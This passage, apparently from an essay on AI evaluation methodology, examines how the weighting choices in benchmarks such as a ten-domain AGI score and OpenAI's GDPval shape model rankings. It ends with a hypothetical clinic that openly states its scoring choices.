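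GPT-5 does at least as well as GPT-4 in all ten domains, so neither these changes nor any others could put GPT-4 ahead unless a weight were negative. People can therefore agree that GPT-5 is better by this test without agreeing on the weights. They would need to agree on the weights to settle how close GPT-5 is to human level, because 32 per cent and 97 per cent are very different scores.

The ranking becomes less secure when a rival has different strengths. A hypothetical system that scores 10 for memory storage, 8 for retrieval and 4 in each of the other domains gets 50 per cent with equal weights, seven points below GPT-5. If we raise the weight of memory storage from 10 to 16 per cent and share the rest equally among the other domains, the hypothetical system just overtakes GPT-5.

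In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects to equal weights for a related reason. Under them, a system gets as much credit for scoring 90 per cent in speed and nothing in memory storage as another gets for scoring 90 per cent in knowledge and nothing in speed. He thinks these failures are very different, because a system that can't retain anything new lacks something essential to general intelligence. If he is right, changing the weights won't solve the problem, because a high enough score elsewhere can always make up for some of the loss. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) identifies using an ordinary average as a separate choice. If we multiplied the ten scores together instead, both GPT-4 and GPT-5 would get zero.

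Hendrycks and colleagues also left out movement and touch, because they wanted to measure the mind rather than the quality of its motors and sensors. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) instead gives half of its generality score to sensory and motor ability. If we apply this weighting to the AGI scores and count a system without a body as having no such ability, GPT-5 falls to 28.5 per cent. A robot that scored 20 per cent on the ten domains and 80 per cent on movement would get 50. Whether this weighting is an improvement depends partly on how much skilled movement relies on the mind, which psychologists can investigate, and partly on what people want the score for.

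The comparison with a "well-educated" adult adds another standard. The sample questions cover the Congress of Vienna and the poses of Greek and Roman statues, and one domain includes English spelling and punctuation. Cole and colleagues retell a story from the anthropologist Laura Bohannan, who wrote under the name Elenore Smith Bowen. Her Nigerian hosts were dismayed that she couldn't remember the names of local plants that every ten-year-old in the village knew. They might reasonably have objected to a standard of general knowledge that includes statues but leaves out those plants.

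Hendrycks and colleagues validate their score mainly by its connection with tests of human abilities, and don't claim that it predicts which jobs AI will take over. People who are strong in one of those abilities tend to be strong in the others, so a test of one gives some information about the rest. GPT-5 scored 10 for mathematics and 0 for memory storage, which suggests that this is less true of machines and that we learn more from the ten separate scores than from their total.

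### Paid work as the standard

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI chose the tasks in *GDPval* by their economic value. They started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 per cent of US gross domestic product. Within each sector they selected the occupations with the highest total wages in which at least 60 per cent of the work is digital, giving 44 occupations in all. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote tasks based on their own work. The tasks take an expert seven hours on average.

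Experts in the same occupation compared a model's work with a human professional's, without being told which was which. They rated the work of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6 per cent of comparisons. It ranked first of the seven models in the 2025 results, ahead of OpenAI's own. A model's score depends on which work the experts prefer, and two human graders gave the same verdict 71 per cent of the time.

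Using total wages means that a million people who earn $30,000 count as much as 200,000 who earn $150,000. But total wages affect only which occupations are included. The published comparison uses 220 tasks, five from each occupation, so every occupation has the same influence on the result. Weighting the tasks by wages would be closer to the stated aim of measuring economic value, and might give a different result.

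The mix of tasks could also change which model comes first. Patwardhan and colleagues found that Claude did better with formatted files such as slides and spreadsheets, while GPT-5 did better with plain text. Suppose one model matches or beats the experts on 40 per cent of plain-text tasks and 55 per cent of formatted ones, and another does so on 50 per cent of plain-text tasks and 40 per cent of formatted ones. The first leads by 47.5 per cent to 45 if the two kinds of task are equally common, but the second leads if more than 60 per cent of the tasks are plain text. Instructions also affect the scores. When the researchers told GPT-5 to check its work and layout carefully, the share of its work that experts preferred rose by five percentage points.

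GDPval leaves out manual work, tasks that require talking to other people or finding out what needs doing, and unpaid work. A list based on wages would count seven hours of looking after a sick child if a hired nurse did it, but not if the child's father did. Someone who thinks pay is a poor guide to what work is worth would reject the outcome altogether.

This objection applies to anyone who takes a model's success at paid office work as proof that it is generally more intelligent, or who assumes that the best-paid tasks are the ones most worth automating. It isn't necessarily a criticism of GDPval. Patwardhan and colleagues don't present their result as a measure of intelligence. They want early evidence of how AI could affect the economy, and wages are a sensible guide to that even if many people earn more or less than they deserve.

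### A measure that states its choices

Designers could save their readers most of this detective work by answering the five questions themselves. Suppose a group of rural clinics wants to choose a program to advise its nurses, and is considering two, called Wren and Heron. It could publish the following statement with the results:

> We want to know which program would give our nurses better advice. We call the result a clinic score, not a measure of intelligence. A program earns a point if at least two of three doctors judge its answer safe and usable. We drew 100 questions at random from those our nurses asked last year, leaving out any in languages that none of our doctors speak. Eighty were routine and twenty were emergencies. Emergencies count for half of the score because we think preventing deaths matters more than saving time. A manager whose main aim is to shorten queues might disagree,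 and might prefer to count how many patients each nurse sees in a day. To validate the score, we will check in a six-month trial whether nurses who use the higher-scoring program have fewer patients who become seriously ill after leaving the clinic. One program, Wren, earned points on 90 per cent of routine questions and 60 per cent of emergencies, for a score of 75. The other, Heron, earned 80 and 75 per cent, for a score of 77.5. If every question counted equally, Wren would win by 84 to 79. Heron leads only if emergencies have more than 40 per cent of the weight.
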